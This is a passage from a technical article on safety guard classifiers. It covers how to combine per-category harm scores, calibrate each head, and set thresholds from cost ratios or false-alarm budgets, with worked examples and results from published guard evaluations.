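If every score is the exact probability given the text, a shared threshold can only make the guard too lenient. Whenever one score reaches the threshold, the probability of at least one harm reaches it too, so the any-category rule never flags a text that it should pass. The rule can miss only borderline texts that might belong to several categories, where the probability of at least one harm reaches the threshold but no single score does.

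### Twelve heads with a 1% false-positive rate

The same bounds apply to false alarms. If each of twelve heads flags 1% of harmless texts, the guard flags between 1% and 12% of them. The rate is 1% if all the heads flag the same texts and 12% if no two heads ever flag the same one. If their errors are independent, it is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11.4\%$$

This is close to the maximum because two heads rarely flag the same text by chance.

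Correlated errors bring the rate down, but less than one might expect. Take twelve copies of the running example's head, each measuring a different signal and each with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. The guard's rate depends on how strongly the signals correlate on harmless texts:

| Correlation between any two signals | Guard's false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% |
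| 0.9 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the guard raises three times as many false alarms as a single head.

An operator who wants an overall false positive rate of at most 1% can limit each of the twelve heads to a twelfth of that, about 0.083%. This keeps the guard within the overall limit however the errors correlate, but in the running example it lowers each head's recall from 0.37 to 0.13. Each additional category tightens the limit on every head and so lowers recall on the others, which is why an operator should switch off the head for any category they don't need.

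This calculation requires the share of entirely harmless texts that each head flags. A head's published false-positive rate can't directly replace that share because it also counts flags on texts that are harmful in some other way, which usually makes it higher when different harms look alike.

The guard's precision falls most when its heads flag the same harmful texts but different harmless ones. Suppose two heads each flag 100 texts, 50 of them harmful, so each has a precision of 50%. If the 50 harmful texts are the same for both heads but the harmless ones are all different, the guard flags 150 texts and its precision is 33%.

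This can happen even with calibrated heads. If half of the texts that one head scores 0.5 are harmful, the head is calibrated at that score. But if all the harmful ones also score 0.5 on the other head, then the texts that score 0.5 only on the first head are harmless, and 0.5 is far too high for them. The earlier guarantee that the rule never flags too much doesn't apply, because it requires each score to be the exact probability for that text, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

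### When separate thresholds are the right choice

Whether heads need to share information depends on which errors count. Suppose a message offers to sell something under a slang name. The name refers to a drug with probability 0.4, a weapon with probability 0.3 and stolen goods with probability 0.3, and only one of these can be right. The best labels depend on the goal:

| Goal | Best labels | Result |
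|---|---|---|
| Fewest wrong labels | None | 1 wrong label on average |
| Exactly the right set of labels | Drugs | Right 40% of the time |
| Highest F1 for this text | All three | F1 of 0.50 |

Dembczyński and colleagues prove that separate thresholds are optimal for the first goal, which researchers call minimising Hamming loss. The expected number of wrong labels is a sum with one term per category, and each term depends only on that category's probability. The best rule is therefore to apply a label whenever its probability is above 0.5. If misses and false alarms are weighted differently, the thresholds change, but the developer can still set each one separately.

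Maximizing the chance of getting the whole set right means choosing the most probable combination of labels, which can't be determined from the individual probabilities alone. In the example, separate thresholds of 0.5 give no labels, which is certainly wrong. According to Dembczyński and colleagues, separate thresholds do find the most probable combination when the categories are conditionally independent or when a single combination has a probability of at least 0.5. Separate thresholds are therefore good enough for most clear-cut texts, but in the worst case they can raise the probability of getting the set wrong by almost 0.5.

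F1 per text compares the predicted labels with the true labels of a single text, whereas the F1 in the previous section compares one head's decisions across many texts. Labelling the message with all three categories gives one correct label out of three, for an F1 of 0.50. Labelling it only "drugs" gives an F1 of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.40. Maximising F1 per text with $m$ categories requires $m^2+1$ numbers describing the joint distribution of the labels. For twelve categories that is 145 numbers, but the guard outputs only twelve.

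Deciding only whether a message is safe or unsafe is another, much simpler goal. The cost rule then applies to the probability of any harm, so the only number still needed is the probability that no category applies. In the example that probability is zero, so the message is certainly harmful, but the any-category rule with a threshold of 0.5 passes it.

Modelling the labels together sometimes helps even with Hamming loss. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) points out that dozens of published results show such gains, although theory doesn't require them. A plausible reason, given by Dembczyński and colleagues, is that learning two labels together works like having more training data if both depend on the text in similar ways. Guards with a shared encoder already get some of this benefit.

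### A separate head for the verdict

The most direct remedy is to train another head to predict whether any category applies, as LionGuard 2 does. Trained with binary cross-entropy, this head estimates the probability of any harm without assumptions about how the categories relate. Tan and colleagues note that using the highest category score as the verdict instead would remove contradictions between LionGuard 2's verdict and its category scores. They also plan to explore calibrating all the heads together.

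If all the scores are calibrated, the bounds allow a simple partial fix. The probability of any harm can't be lower than that of the most likely category, so the operator can replace the overall score with the highest category score whenever the category score is higher. If the overall head gives a text 0.3 and the hate head gives it 0.6, the verdict should use 0.6. With a shared threshold, the guard then never passes a text that any category head flags, and it can still flag texts on which several categories have moderate scores.

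The choice of rule can also affect comparisons between guards. Tan and colleagues took LionGuard 2's verdicts from its separate head but applied the any-category rule at 0.5 to the competing guards. Some of LionGuard 2's lead in F1 may therefore come from the rule rather than better detection.

One practical disadvantage of a separate head for overall harm is that training fixes its definition of harm. An operator who allows vulgar language can switch off a vulgarity head but can't remove vulgarity from an overall score.

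### Combining the scores

An operator who can't retrain the guard can fit a small model on top of its scores, using texts with a label for whether any harm is present. The simplest choice is a logistic regression on all the logits:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{any harm}) = b + \sum_c w_c z_c$$

Unlike the any-category rule, this model can flag a text because of several moderate scores. But very low logits for irrelevant categories can outweigh one obvious harm. One way to avoid this is to calculate the probability of any harm as if the categories were independent, and then fit a correction to that single number.

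Averaging the scores has the same weakness. A text that certainly belongs to one of 14 categories and to none of the others has an average score of 0.07. Ji and colleagues tried both the maximum and the average of 14 classifiers' scores as the penalty for harmful answers when training a language model. GPT-4 judged the model trained with the maximum less harmful than the original in 64.5% of comparisons, and the model trained with the average less harmful in 59.1%. Ji and colleagues suggest that uneven correlations among the categories may explain the difference, and add that a text in several categories isn't necessarily worse than a text in one.

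Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, combine scores using explicit rules, such as "self-harm implies unsafe" or "self-harm instructions imply self-harm". The method has three steps:

1. List every combination of yes-or-no answers for the categories and for an overall "unsafe" label.
2. Give each combination a weight, which is the product of the probabilities that the scores assign to its answers, multiplied by $e^{w}$ for every rule it satisfies. A larger $w$ makes a rule stricter.
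3. Divide the total weight of the combinations marked "unsafe" by the total weight of all combinations.

Suppose the overall score and five category scores are all 0.3, and the rules that each category implies "unsafe" are very strict. Combinations that contain a harm but not the "unsafe" label then have almost no weight, and the result is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7^5} \approx 0.72$$

If one category scored 0.3 and the other four scored 0, the result would be 0.38. The maximum score is 0.3 in both cases.

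Kang and Li compared this method with taking the maximum of the same category scores, which came from three existing guards. The area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six benchmarks, was 0.869 with the rules and 0.816 with the maximum. The number of combinations doubles with each added category, but reasoning within groups of related categories cut inference time to 6% of the time needed for the full calculation, with almost no loss of accuracy. The rules improved ranking, but an operator would still need to choose a threshold.

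It is less clear whether the gain comes from knowing how harms co-occur. Kang and Li also learned the rule weights from simulated data. They drew scores at random and labelled an example unsafe if any of its scores exceeded 0.5. These data respect the hand-written implications but otherwise contain no information about real correlations. Yet they worked about as well as real data on the two datasets where Kang and Li compared the approaches. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the hand-written rules and from letting moderate scores add up.

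### Classifier chains

A classifier chain puts the categories in order and gives each head the answers for the earlier categories as extra inputs. *Bayes-Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains* develops a version that estimates the probability of every combination of labels by multiplying the probabilities along the chain.

For a safe-or-unsafe verdict, only one of these combinations matters, namely the one in which every answer is no. Let $q_c$ be the probability that category $c$ applies, given the text and given that no earlier category does. Then

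$$P(\text{any harm}) = 1 - \prod_c (1 - q_c)$$

This formula is exact for any dependence between categories, although it has the same form as the one for independent categories. Suppose two categories each have a probability of 0.3. If they always occur together, $q_2$ is 0 and the result is 0.3. If they never occur together, $q_2$ is $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43, and the result is 0.6.

Finding the most probable set of labels takes more work, because twelve categories have 4,096 combinations. A chain also has to be trained as part of the guard, and mistakes in the early heads affect the later ones. For a safe-or-unsafe verdict, a separate head estimates the same probability more simply, so a chain is mainly worth considering when the operator needs to know exactly which categories apply.

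### Searching for all the thresholds together

The last remedy keeps the any-category rule but chooses the thresholds based on the verdict they produce together. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek et al., 2022) presents TruSThresh, a method for platforms that buy category scores from an outside moderation service. In one of its two scenarios, users report content, the system automatically removes whatever is clearly harmful, and human moderators review the rest. The operator sets a target precision, such as a human moderator's, and wants the highest recall possible while meeting it.

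TruSThresh replaces each score with its rank among all the texts, so that the heads share a common scale. It then adjusts all the thresholds at once to minimise

$$L = -\text{recall} + \alpha \max(\text{target precision} - \text{precision},\; 0)$$

where a large $\alpha$ makes missing the target expensive. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes no verdicts, so this loss gives no indication of which way to move. To get a direction, the method temporarily treats each threshold as a gradual transition, in which only texts with nearby scores have an influence. It also learns how wide each transition should be. The whole search takes a few seconds.

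Son and colleagues tested the method on nine heads that detect different kinds of Korean hate speech, using the any-category rule. They compared it with a threshold of 0.5 on every head, with tuning each head by itself, and with a model trained specifically for the overall verdict. The table shows recall at each target precision:

| Method | Target 0.90 | Target 0.95 | Target 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
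| 0.5 on every head | 0.91 | Missed the target | Missed the target |
| Each head tuned by itself | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Joint search | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Model trained for the verdict | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

At a precision target of 0.90, a threshold of 0.5 did as well as the purpose-trained model and far better than tuning the heads one by one. That threshold gives a fixed precision, which here happened to be between 0.90 and 0.95, so it met the lowest target but not the other two.

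Tuning each head separately probably did badly because every head had to reach the target precision. A head that flags the wrong kind of hate speech counts as mistaken, even though the overall verdict is right. To reach the target, a weak head may need a threshold so high that it catches almost nothing.

The joint results are probably slightly overstated. They are the best of three settings of $\alpha$, and Son and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds and measured recall on the same texts. With only nine thresholds to fit, this is unlikely to explain much of the difference between 0.49 and 0.85.

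In the other scenario, the system lets clearly harmless content skip human review only if every head's score is below its threshold. With a target precision of 0.90, both simple methods fell short, while joint search cleared 31% of the harmless texts and the purpose-trained model cleared 28%. Son and colleagues also used 23,596 moderated samples from Azar, a social app, with ten heads and a more complicated rule. At a precision of 0.985, joint search had 6.5% higher relative recall than thresholds that moderation experts had set by hand.

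But joint search can lower recall in one category to raise the total. Suppose two heads are like the one in the running example, except that harmful texts average 3 on one head's signal and 1 on the other's. The two harms are equally common, and the heads together are allowed to flag 1% of harmless texts, with no overlap. Dividing the false alarms equally gives recalls of 66% and 6%. The division that catches the most harmful texts overall gives 74% and 2%. Total recall rises from 36% to 38%, but the guard catches even less of the harm it was already bad at detecting. If that harm is serious, the operator should add a minimum recall for its category to the search.

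## Calibrating each head so that its scores are probabilities

The cost rule, the F1 theorem and the bounds on overall harm all require scores that match frequencies, and a guard's raw scores often don't. A calibrator is a small function, fitted after training on a held-out calibration set, that turns a head's score into a probability. It lets an operator set a threshold from costs and compare one head's scores with another's, but it doesn't make the head better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

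### What calibration leaves unchanged

If a calibrator $g$ is strictly increasing, higher scores always become higher probabilities. Flagging texts that score at least $t$ is then the same as flagging texts whose calibrated probability is at least $g(t)$. The head can therefore produce exactly the same confusion matrices as before, so its ROC-AUC, its best achievable F1 and its recall at any given false-positive rate stay the same.

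*SRCWDNet* (2026), a classifier that assigns several labels to satellite images, fits one calibrator for all labels and then searches for the threshold with the highest F1 on each label. It is easy to overlook that the calibration can't change the final decisions, apart from small effects of the search grid, and so matters only to someone who reads the probabilities.

What changes is the meaning of a threshold. Take the running example's head, calibrated for traffic with 1% harm, and use it where only 0.1% of texts are harmful. Every score now overstates the odds about tenfold. An operator who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm sets the threshold at 0.05, as the cost rule says. On 100,000 texts, 100 of them harmful:

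| | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores, threshold 0.05 | 57 | 3,390 | 4,210 |
| Calibrated scores, threshold 0.05 | 16 | 143 | 1,730 |
| No guard | 0 | 0 | 1,900 |

With uncorrected scores, the guard costs more than twice as much as having no guard. The operator could have achieved the results in the second row without a calibrator by setting the threshold at 0.35, but could not have found that threshold from the raw scores alone.

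The guarantee applies to each head separately. Under the any-category rule with a shared threshold, separate calibrators can change which head or which text has the highest score, so the guard's overall ROC-AUC can change even though each head's stays the same. This change is often a reason to calibrate, since a shared threshold makes little sense if a score of 0.3 means a probability of 0.6 on one head and 0.03 on another.

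### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram sorts texts into bins by score and plots, for each bin, the share of texts that are harmful against the average score. A calibrated head's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

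$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,h_b - s_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ texts fall in bin $b$, $s_b$ is their average score and $h_b$ is the share that are harmful. The absolute value stops overconfidence in some bins from cancelling underconfidence in others. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested a moderation model called Jev on comments that might break the rules of Reddit communities. In one setting its average confidence was 68.0% and its accuracy 71.2%, a difference of only 3.2 points, but its ECE was 16.5% because it was too confident on some comments and not confident enough on others.

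The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the label $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score gets worse when scores are miscalibrated and also when they separate the classes badly. ECE ignores separation, so a head that gives every text the same score, equal to the prevalence, has an ECE of zero but is useless. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares calibrators by how much they reduce the Brier score. No calibrator can improve a head's ability to separate the classes, so any reduction must come from better calibration, and discarding information makes the score worse.

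Brier scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Mazzoni and Failla tested a second model, Laya, on 3,689 Bluesky posts, 30% of them unsafe. Showing Laya five similar labelled posts improved its ranking, raising its ROC-AUC from 0.658 to 0.723, but made its probabilities less accurate, raising its Brier score from 0.313 to 0.447. Both Brier scores are worse than the 0.21 that a constant score of 0.30 would have had.

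### A rare head with an error below 1%

The uncorrected head from the first table looks well calibrated by ECE. Its reliability diagram, in three bins:

| Score | Texts | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 98,565 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,377 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and above | 58 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

ECE is 0.76%. More bins would give the same figure, because every score is too high and so no errors cancel within a bin. The 58 texts that a default threshold would flag have an average score of 0.63, but only one in six is harmful. They add only 0.03 percentage points to the ECE because they make up 0.06% of the texts.

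The Brier score does reveal the problem, provided one compares it with a constant:

| Scores | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected head | 0.76% | 0.00167 |
| 0.001 for every text | 0 | 0.00100 |
| Calibrated head | 0 | 0.00097 |

The uncorrected head does worse than a constant prediction. The calibrated head beats the constant by only about 3%, because so few texts are harmful that there is little squared error to remove.

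*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes an expected calibration error (ECE) for classifiers with one sigmoid per label. The method splits each label's texts at a score of 0.5, divides each side into up to five bins of equal size, and averages the bins' calibration gaps without weighting them by the number of texts, so the few positive predictions count as much as all the negative ones. By this measure, the uncorrected head's error is about 24%.

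Their bins also hold more data. On a collection of news articles, 73% of the non-empty bins of equal width contained ten or fewer articles, compared with 22% of theirs. A point based on ten texts is an unreliable estimate, so a reliability diagram for a rare head should show the number of texts in each bin.

### Errors that cancel between heads

Evaluators often pool the scores of all heads before binning. Suppose the hate head gives 1,000 texts a score of 0.5 and 200 of them are hateful, while the crime head gives 1,000 texts a score of 0.5 and 800 of them are criminal. The pooled bin has an average score of 0.5 and a positive share of 0.5, so it adds nothing to ECE even though each head is wrong by 30 percentage points. Henning and colleagues make this argument against earlier work that pools labels, and calculate the error for each label before averaging.

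Pooling also dilutes a rare head's errors even further than its own negatives do, because most pairs of a text and a head are easy negatives with scores near zero. A guard with twelve heads adds twelve of these pairs for every ordinary text.

Henning and colleagues used their own measure to compare ways of training a BERT text classifier on news articles with 103 possible topics. Rare topics had fewer than 100 training examples.

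| Training | Macro F1 | Error, all topics | Error, rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 67.8% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Positives count double or more | | | |
| – weight of 2 | 68.7% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| – weight set by rarity | 67.2% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| Oversampling of rare topics | 68.7% | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| Focal loss | 68.7% | 5.4% | 6.3% |

The weights harmed calibration, as theory predicts. Subtracting the log of the weight from the logits might have removed much of the error, but the comparison doesn't include that correction. Focal loss pulls scores towards the middle, which here seems to have offset the network's overconfidence. That was luck, and a different network could need a different amount of focal loss.

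### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logit by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$p = \sigma(z/T)$$

The developer chooses the temperature $T$ that minimises binary cross-entropy on the calibration set. Values above 1 move every score towards 0.5, and values below 1 move every score away from it. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) notes that the method is hard to overfit because it has only one parameter.

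Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence, but not logits that are consistently too high or too low, because it leaves a logit of zero at zero. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags the same texts before and after scaling, and *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, confirms that temperature scaling left false-alarm and miss rates unchanged.

Heads for rare categories often have a shift, caused by class weights or a change in prevalence. Fitting a temperature to the uncorrected head above gives about 0.6, even with unlimited calibration data. This lowers the many small scores, which accounts for most of the reduction in loss, but it also raises the large ones. The 58 highest-scoring texts now average 0.70 instead of 0.63, although only 17% of them are harmful.

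### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds an offset:

$$p = \sigma(a z + b)$$

Platt scaling again chooses its two parameters by minimising cross-entropy, so it is a logistic regression with the logit as its only input. The mapping from logit to probability is strictly increasing as long as $a$ is positive. If the logits of harmless and harmful texts follow bell curves of equal width, as in the running example, Platt scaling can calibrate a head perfectly. For the uncorrected head, it does so with $a = 1$ and $b = -2.3$.

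If the curves have different widths, the right correction also needs a term in $z^2$. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports that adding this term improved calibration in practice. But a quadratic function rises on one side of its turning point and falls on the other, so a developer should check that the corrected score still rises over the whole range of logits.

The input to the formula has to be the logit. Berta and colleagues also applied the formula to scores between 0 and 1, and in 832 experiments with classical models on tabular data, this was worse than not calibrating.

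When there are few harmful texts, the weakness of Platt scaling is that its estimates are noisy. If the running example's head has a calibration set of 2,000 texts, 20 of them harmful, then for a text with a true probability of 0.5, about 95% of calibrators fitted to such sets will estimate a probability between about 0.28 and 0.72. Most of the harmful texts score far below 0.5, so the fit has to extrapolate to the scores where the threshold may be.

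### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all functions with this property, it picks the one that minimises the squared error on the calibration set. The algorithm sorts the texts by score and starts with each text in its own group. Whenever a group has a larger share of harmful texts than the group above it, the algorithm merges the two. Once no such pairs remain, each group's share of harmful texts becomes the calibrated probability for its range of scores.

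The result is a staircase that can follow almost any shape, given enough data. All texts on one step get the same probability, so the staircase is not strictly increasing. These ties can move ROC-AUC in either direction on new data. They also remove operating points, so the best achievable F1 can fall but can't rise.

Isotonic regression performs worst on heads for rare categories. With the same 2,000 texts, the highest-scoring text is harmful about three times in four. When it is, it forms the top step alone, and every later text that scores at least as high gets a probability of exactly 1, although the true probability there is typically around 0.8. All texts that score below the lowest-scoring harmful one, usually more than half of the total, get a probability of exactly 0.

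A variant called centred isotonic regression connects the middles of the steps with straight lines, which preserves the order of most texts. It did better than the standard version in the *CalArena* tests. Across 1,159 two-class experiments, Platt scaling on logits and two closely related three-parameter methods performed best on average. Their advantage was large for neural image classifiers and small for classical models on tabular data. Berta and colleagues tested no text classifiers, so the ranking is only a reasonable starting point for guards.

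### One calibrator per head or a shared one

The heads of a guard share an encoder, which may make them all overconfident to a similar degree. Their offsets are less likely to match, since they depend on each category's class weight and prevalence. A natural compromise is therefore one temperature for the whole guard and a separate offset $b_c$ for each head:

$$p_c = \sigma(z_c/T + b_c)$$

The common heads largely determine $T$, so the rare head's data only have to determine its offset. The table shows how much this helps in the running example at 1% prevalence, assuming the shared temperature is right for the rare head.

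| Calibrator for the rare head | Harmful texts in its calibration set | Likely answers when the true probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own Platt scaling | 20 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Shared temperature, own offset | 20 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Own Platt scaling | 200 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

With a couple of hundred harmful texts, a head can have its own Platt calibrator. With a few dozen, sharing the temperature across heads is safer. With fewer than ten, even a fitted offset is mostly guesswork, so it is better to calculate the offset from the class weight and the prevalence and use the few examples as a check. Sharing the whole calibrator, including the offset, makes sense only for heads with the same training weights and similar changes in prevalence.

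*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* automates a similar compromise by fitting a flexible calibrator with penalties that pull it towards simpler forms when calibration data are scarce. It is designed for mutually exclusive classes, so a guard developer would have to adapt it. Standard multi-class calibration tools also need adapting, because they often rescale the results to sum to 1. That would make the scores of independent heads depend on one another, so each head needs the two-class version instead.

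The calibration set should resemble real traffic. Developers often add extra harmful texts to get enough examples, which makes the fitted offset too high. The prevalence correction described earlier can bring it back down.

### Calibration errors in language-model guards

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guards on twelve benchmarks. These guards write "safe" or "unsafe", and their scores come from the probabilities of those words. ECE here compares the guard's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

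They then tried to correct the scores with temperature scaling, fitting each guard's temperature on one small benchmark, XSTest, and using it everywhere. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. This method measures the guard's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank text and divides that bias out of its scores, which shifts the logit by a constant without rescaling it.

| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
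|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Temperature scaling reduced the average error on responses for eight of the nine guards. Contextual calibration reduced the error on prompts for five of six guards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it when no labelled data are available.

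Both results are weaker than they look. The prompt averages include XSTest itself, on which Llama Guard's error fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Without XSTest, temperature scaling reduced Llama Guard's average error only from 29.8% to 29.1%. Two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so any shift towards "unsafe" reduces the error on them. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration shifts its scores strongly towards "unsafe". WildGuard's error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where about a third of the prompts are harmful.

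A little data of the right kind helped more. Liu and colleagues set aside 100 examples from the training set of another benchmark, WildGuardMix, fitted new temperatures on them and measured the error on its test set:

| Texts | Guard | Original | XSTest temperature | Own temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Prompts | Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
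| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Responses | Llama Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Responses | Llama Guard 2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Responses | Llama Guard 3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

The remaining errors are large, perhaps because temperature scaling can't shift the scores of a guard that is biased towards "safe". Liu and colleagues didn't try Platt scaling, which could shift them.

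Underconfidence can also cause calibration error. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. If all of those prompts are harmful, it caught about 87% of them, so wrong verdicts account for at most 13 points of the ECE. The rest must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence, and a temperature above 1 would lower that confidence further.

Among more recent guards, too, the best classifiers are not always the best calibrated. Lek and colleagues report that LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE in their comparison, at 8.75%, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers but had less reliable confidence. They also report the share of texts that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This is useful alongside ECE because it measures the errors that no reasonable threshold would catch.

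### Saturated scores

Calibration can't help when nearly all texts get the same few scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards for systems that handle both text and images. ResponseGuard has two billion parameters. It reads the request, the response and any image in one pass and outputs a single sigmoid score. The other guard has three billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

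ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. The reasoning guard had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A calibrator gives equal scores equal probabilities. It could correctly map a score of 1 from the reasoning guard to a probability of, say, 0.85, but any threshold would still flag all the texts with that score or pass them all. If more than 1% of harmless texts score 1, the only way to keep the false positive rate within a 1% limit is to pass every text with that score. Storing logits helps if rounding caused the ties. It helps less if the model's written reasoning has already settled on a verdict, because the logits may then be a poor guide to which verdicts are doubtful.

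ResponseGuard limits its logit to between −10 and 10, which allows intermediate scores. Na didn't test whether this limit is why ResponseGuard is well calibrated, and the two guards differ in many ways besides the reasoning. The paper also doesn't give ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so the size of its advantage at that rate is unknown.

Na also found that if ResponseGuard abstains on the half of cases with scores closest to 0.5, the error rate on the rest falls from 17.2% to 5.5%. This drop comes from how the scores rank the cases, not from calibration, as Na claims. Temperature scaling doesn't change which cases are closest to 0.5, so ResponseGuard would have abstained on the same half whether its ECE was 4.3% or 1.5%.

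A well-calibrated classifier can still raise many false alarms. When ResponseGuard checked answers after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Each sentence gives the guard another chance to flag a harmless answer, much as each extra head does under the any-category rule.

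## Setting a threshold from a false-alarm budget

Many operators can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but they know how many false alarms they can handle. They can turn that false-alarm budget, the highest false-positive rate they accept, into a threshold using only the scores of harmless texts. The scores don't have to be calibrated. However, small budgets require thousands of harmless texts, and operators can't tell from the budget how much harm the guard will catch.

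### From budget to threshold

For a budget of 1%, the procedure is:

1. Collect harmless texts, say 1,000, from the traffic that the guard will screen. None of them should come from its training data.
2. Score them with the finished guard.
3. Set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that ten of the 1,000 texts reach it.
4. Score a separate set of harmful texts and measure recall at this threshold.

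The harmful texts in step 4 don't affect the threshold. If recall is too low, the operator needs a bigger budget or a better guard. If the guard has several heads, they share the budget, as described earlier.

In the running example, a signal threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless texts and 37% of harmful ones, for a recall of 0.37. This threshold corresponds to a score of 0.125 on the head calibrated for 1% prevalence and 0.93 on the head trained on balanced data, so both heads flag the same texts when their thresholds are set at these scores.

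A false-alarm budget still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.125 is right if a miss is 7 times as bad. If prevalence were 0.1%, the same 1% budget would be right if a miss were 70 times as bad. An operator who finds the implied ratio unreasonable should reconsider the budget.

Real traffic contains some harmful texts, which a reviewer has to exclude in step 1. This takes little labelling, because only the highest-scoring texts affect the threshold. The reviewer can start at the top of the list and stop at the tenth harmless text, which in the running example means reading about 14 texts. Without the review, harmful texts would count as false alarms and use up part of the budget, so the threshold would be too high. In the example, the true false-positive rate would be about 0.7% and recall 0.32.

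*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows how much recall can depend on the budget. It takes thresholds from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measures recall on 105 harmful requests that a chat model had answered. The table compares one guard before and after fine-tuning with the running example:

| Budget | Running example | Original guard | Fine-tuned guard |
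|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.5% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 2% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The original guard catches less with a false-alarm budget of 10% than the fine-tuned guard does with 0.5%. The budget also applies only to texts like those used to set the threshold. For example, the original guard's threshold that flagged 5% of WildChat conversations flagged 8% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

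A guard with a high F1 can still miss many harmful items when its threshold is set to meet a false-alarm budget. Ovalle and colleagues set each guard's threshold to flag at most 5% of the safe items in their benchmark. The language model GLM had the second-highest F1 on responses, 81.3%, but caught only 48.3% of harmful responses within this budget, while their own guard caught 93.2%. On requests, their guard caught 78.6% of harmful items within the budget, down from about 91% at its default threshold.

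### How many harmless texts are enough?

Another sample of 1,000 harmless texts would have a different tenth-highest score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how much the true false-positive rate varies as a result. If the threshold is the $m$-th highest of $n$ harmless scores, the true rate follows a known distribution:

$$\text{false-positive rate} \sim \text{Beta}(m,\; n+1-m)$$

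This holds for any guard with continuous scores. With $m = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the average is 1.0%, but the 95% range for the true rate is 0.5% to 1.7%. In the running example, recall would then be between 0.28 and 0.45.

The relative spread of the estimated false-alarm rate depends mainly on $m$, the number of harmless texts at or above the threshold. To know the rate to within about a fifth of its value, an operator needs roughly 100 such texts, which takes about 10,000 harmless texts in total for a budget of 1% and 100,000 for a budget of 0.1%.

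Checking a threshold that is already fixed takes fewer texts if the guard flags none of them. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for the same problem in medicine, where no patient in a small trial has had a side effect. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ harmless texts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

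$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

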